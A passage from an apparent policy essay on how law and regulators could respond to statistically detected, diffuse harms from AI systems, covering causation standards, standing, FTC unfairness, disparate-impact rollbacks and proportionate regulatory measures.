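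RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Twelve had fallen ill within a week of a dose. After about 1.5 million doses, the CDC would have expected 14 to 16 infants to develop the condition within a week of a dose by chance, so the reports alone did not show an excess. But doctors report only some cases to VAERS, and early results from other studies suggested a higher risk. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October, after further studies also suggested a higher risk. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

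The CDC was right to act before it had proof, and the suspension did little harm in a country where the virus rarely killed. In poorer countries, the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, and a vaccine with the same risk would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Whether a signal justifies withdrawing a product therefore depends on what people lose without the product, even when the harm is real.

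### Proving that a system harmed one person

In a civil lawsuit, the person suing has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, which means a probability above 50%. Some American courts infer that a population study can prove an individual's case only if it shows a relative risk above 2. At exactly 2, the product causes as many cases as everything else combined, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any particular one. The general formula is

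probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

For the AI system in the worked example, this gives (1.2 − 1) ÷ 1.2, or one in six. Under the doubling rule, all 120,000 patients would lose if they had no other evidence, even though the system caused 20,000 of their hospital stays.

According to Schachtman Law, the blog of a lawyer who defends companies, a federal appeals court applied the rule in 1995 in a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. Another held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling of risk. But the blog's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* also lists appeals courts that rejected or reversed this approach. In one case, about people who lived near the Hanford nuclear site, the court reasoned that a doubling matters when nobody has established that a product can cause the illness, but scientists already knew that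 radiation could.

The formula can also give the wrong answer for an individual. If all 20,000 extra stays were among the heaviest 10% of users, the rate for those one million people would be 30 per 1,000 instead of 10, a relative risk of 3. Each heavy user in hospital could then show a two-in-three chance that the system caused the stay. Whether anyone can win a case may therefore depend on the company's usage records.

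Relative risk can also miss harm when a system makes an illness happen sooner. Suppose a system makes 100 people have a heart attack this year instead of next year. Over the two years, the number of heart attacks is the same with or without the system, so the relative risk is 1, even though the system harmed all 100 people. The reference manual that American judges use warns that the doubling rule can fail in such cases. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for each period after exposure began. That would work in this example, but it would be much less informative if the system brought everyone's illness forward by only a few weeks.

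English law makes an exception for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, because doctors cannot tell which exposure caused it. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court held an employer liable although its asbestos had raised a worker's risk by only 18%, slightly less than the 20% in the AI example. The courts have kept this exception narrow.

A company could instead pay each patient according to the probability that it caused the injury. In the worked example, each of the 120,000 patients would receive a sixth of €6,000, or €1,000, and the company would pay €120 million, equal to the damage it did. But most of the money would go to people it had not harmed, and the 20,000 it had harmed would get only a sixth of what they lost. The scheme would therefore be better at making the company take care than at compensating its victims.

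### Who may sue

Before an American federal court considers causation, the person suing must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could claim damages, because a false entry that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete injury.

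Under that ruling, AI users who face a higher risk but haven't yet fallen ill will usually be unable to claim damages in federal court. The patients in the worked example have a concrete injury, but they would still have to link it to the system. Pupils whose essays have grown more alike probably have no injury that a federal court would recognise. State courts can set their own rules on standing, so some of these people might be able to sue there.

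The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers. They can get an order stopping an unlawful practice without proving that any individual consumer suffered a loss. The AI Act is among the laws they can enforce this way. This is useful for aggregate harm, but only if the company has broken a rule. The directive also covers only consumers, which leaves out most job applicants. An organisation seeking compensation must still satisfy national rules on causation.

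### Small harms to many people

Regulators have more freedom than private claimants. The US FTC said in 1980 that it would treat an injury to consumers as unfair if the injury was substantial, benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. According to a footnote in that statement, an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". Congress put the three-part test into law in 1994, in a provision that also covers practices *likely* to cause such an injury.

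The extra hospital stays would probably meet two of the conditions. The average loss is €12 per user, but the total is €120 million, and users had no way of seeing the risk, so they could not have avoided it. The remaining condition is harder to judge, because the FTC considers a practice's net effects and the cost of any remedy. If the system also saved its users a lot of money, the FTC might not consider it unfair.

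Harms that users welcome are less likely to qualify. Under the policy, emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though they may in extreme cases with clearly demonstrated, tangible injury. The maker of a companion app could also argue that users chose the app and could have stopped using it. Growing similarity among essays would probably not qualify either, since the policy excludes trivial and speculative harms.

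### Discrimination without intent

Disparate-impact law, the American counterpart of the EU's ban on indirect discrimination, relies on statistics more directly. It can make an employer or lender liable for a neutral policy even if nobody intended to discriminate. But the Supreme Court said in 2015 that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can identify the policy that causes it. The defendant can then justify the policy, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful alternative would have served the same purpose.

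The federal government has largely stopped using this approach. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In August 2026, the FTC voted 2-0 to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims and agreed to modify some obligations in earlier settlements over car sales.

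The new credit rules took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging them. The plaintiffs in the first did not ask the court to suspend the rules during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Two other groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

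Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the new rules do not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law. A lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race can still be liable for intentional discrimination. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

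The FTC opposes this kind of liability in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It argues that Congress never gave it the power to enforce such liability, that disparities often begin outside the business, and that almost any policy affects some groups more than others. A business that fears liability may therefore adjust its decisions by race to equalise the results. The statement also criticises guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses when no racial data exist, because the guesses are often wrong for minorities.

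These are serious objections, especially if a vendor responds to a poor audit result by giving each group a different cut-off score. But the statement's claim that disparate-impact liability serves no beneficial purpose is hard to reconcile with the health-risk score that disadvantaged Black patients. Its developers apparently did not intend to discriminate, so a law against intentional discrimination would probably not have applied. The obvious remedy was to predict illness instead of cost, which requires no racial balancing. The Justice Department said in June 2026 that an alternative to an employer's policy should serve the employer's legitimate goals "just as well". By a similar standard, predicting illness would clearly be acceptable if the hospital wanted to help the sickest patients, but perhaps not if it mainly wanted to save money.

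### Harm to society and the risk of overreach

Smuha's broader objection is that laws built on individual rights would miss societal harm, such as damage to democracy or the rule of law, even if every victim could sue successfully. Under EU environmental law, people can obtain information about pollution without giving a reason, comment on projects before officials approve them, and challenge some public decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. An independent agency also monitors the state of the environment. Smuha proposes similar rights for AI, along with public impact assessments and a body to monitor AI's effects on society.

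Smuha was writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not give people a right to complain to the authorities. The final Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain, and its definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole. But the cumulative effects of lawful systems remain what Kommerskollegium calls a blind spot.

The main worry about Smuha's proposal is that a regulator with power over vague harms could use that power against almost anything it disliked. Smuha acknowledges that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking it down into more concrete elements, as existing international indices do. That would make monitoring possible, but officials would still have to decide how much each element matters and how much of any decline to blame on AI.

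The FTC's history gives some support to this worry. In 1978, it proposed banning television advertising aimed at young children, and critics accused it of trying to be the nation's nanny. Howard Beales, who later ran its consumer protection bureau, said in a 2003 FTC speech that the agency had misused its unfairness power in the 1970s to legislate against perceived violations of public policy. Congress pushed back, and in the 1990s the FTC almost entirely avoided the power. Overreach can therefore also weaken later enforcement against well-established harms.

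This is a good argument against letting a regulator ban products because of a vague harm, but a much weaker one against letting it collect data. People who disagree about whether uniform essays are harmful can still agree to measure how uniform they are. Smuha's proposals for public information and monitoring are therefore easier to defend than a broad power to ban products.

### Matching the response to the evidence

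A regulator could set a low standard of proof for mild measures and a higher one for drastic measures. Let *p* be the probability that a signal is real, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *L* what the measure costs whether or not the signal is real. The measure is worth taking if *pH* is greater than *L*, or

p > L ÷ H

The table applies this to the worked example, in which the hospital stays cost €120 million a year, or €10 million a month. The costs of the measures are invented, and the figures leave out suffering and deaths.

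| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the signal is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data request that brings a fix forward by a month | €100,000 | €10 million | Above 1% |
| Return to an earlier, safer version for three months | €3 million | €30 million | Above 10% |
| Ban for a year | €360 million | €120 million | None is high enough |

One statistical signal is enough to justify a request for data, even if it comes from a search through hundreds of outcomes. In the earlier example, about one apparent harm in four was real because the system affected 10 of the 1,000 outcomes. If it had affected only one, about 3% of apparent harms would have been real, which would still justify a request for data but not a rollback. The regulator could use the company's data to check whether heavier users fare worse and whether the problem began with a particular version.

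A regulator should require a change to the product only if a signal has survived a second test or a first signal has a plausible explanation. It could then order a controlled rollback, in which the company returns a random half of its users to the earlier version. This would test whether the signal is real and, if it is, protect the users who were moved back. Detecting a rise from 2.5 to 3 hospital stays per 1,000 people over three months would take about 172,000 people in each group, which is easy for a system with 10 million users. But somebody would need to link the two groups to hospital records, and the rollback would have the same limits as a randomised holdback.

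A regulator should order a permanent change to a system only if it has evidence that the system more likely than not causes net harm, and that the change would reduce it. The regulator would not have to identify any victims. Once the AI Act's delayed high-risk rules take effect, national authorities will be able to require changes to a system that complies with those rules but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests.

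In the table, a ban would do more harm than good even if the regulator were certain that the system caused damage, because people would lose benefits worth three times that damage. A ban needs strong evidence that the harm exceeds the benefits and that no milder measure would work. The evidence might meet that standard for a companion app with few benefits and a fault that nobody can fix.

A fine punishes past conduct, so the regulator should have to prove that the company broke a specific duty, such as a duty to investigate a signal or hand over data. It would be unfair to fine a company just because a later study found a harm that nobody could reasonably have detected at the time.

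A temporary measure should also have an end date, after which the regulator must either produce stronger evidence or lift the measure. Otherwise a false alarm can affect people for years, as the precaution about Menactra did.
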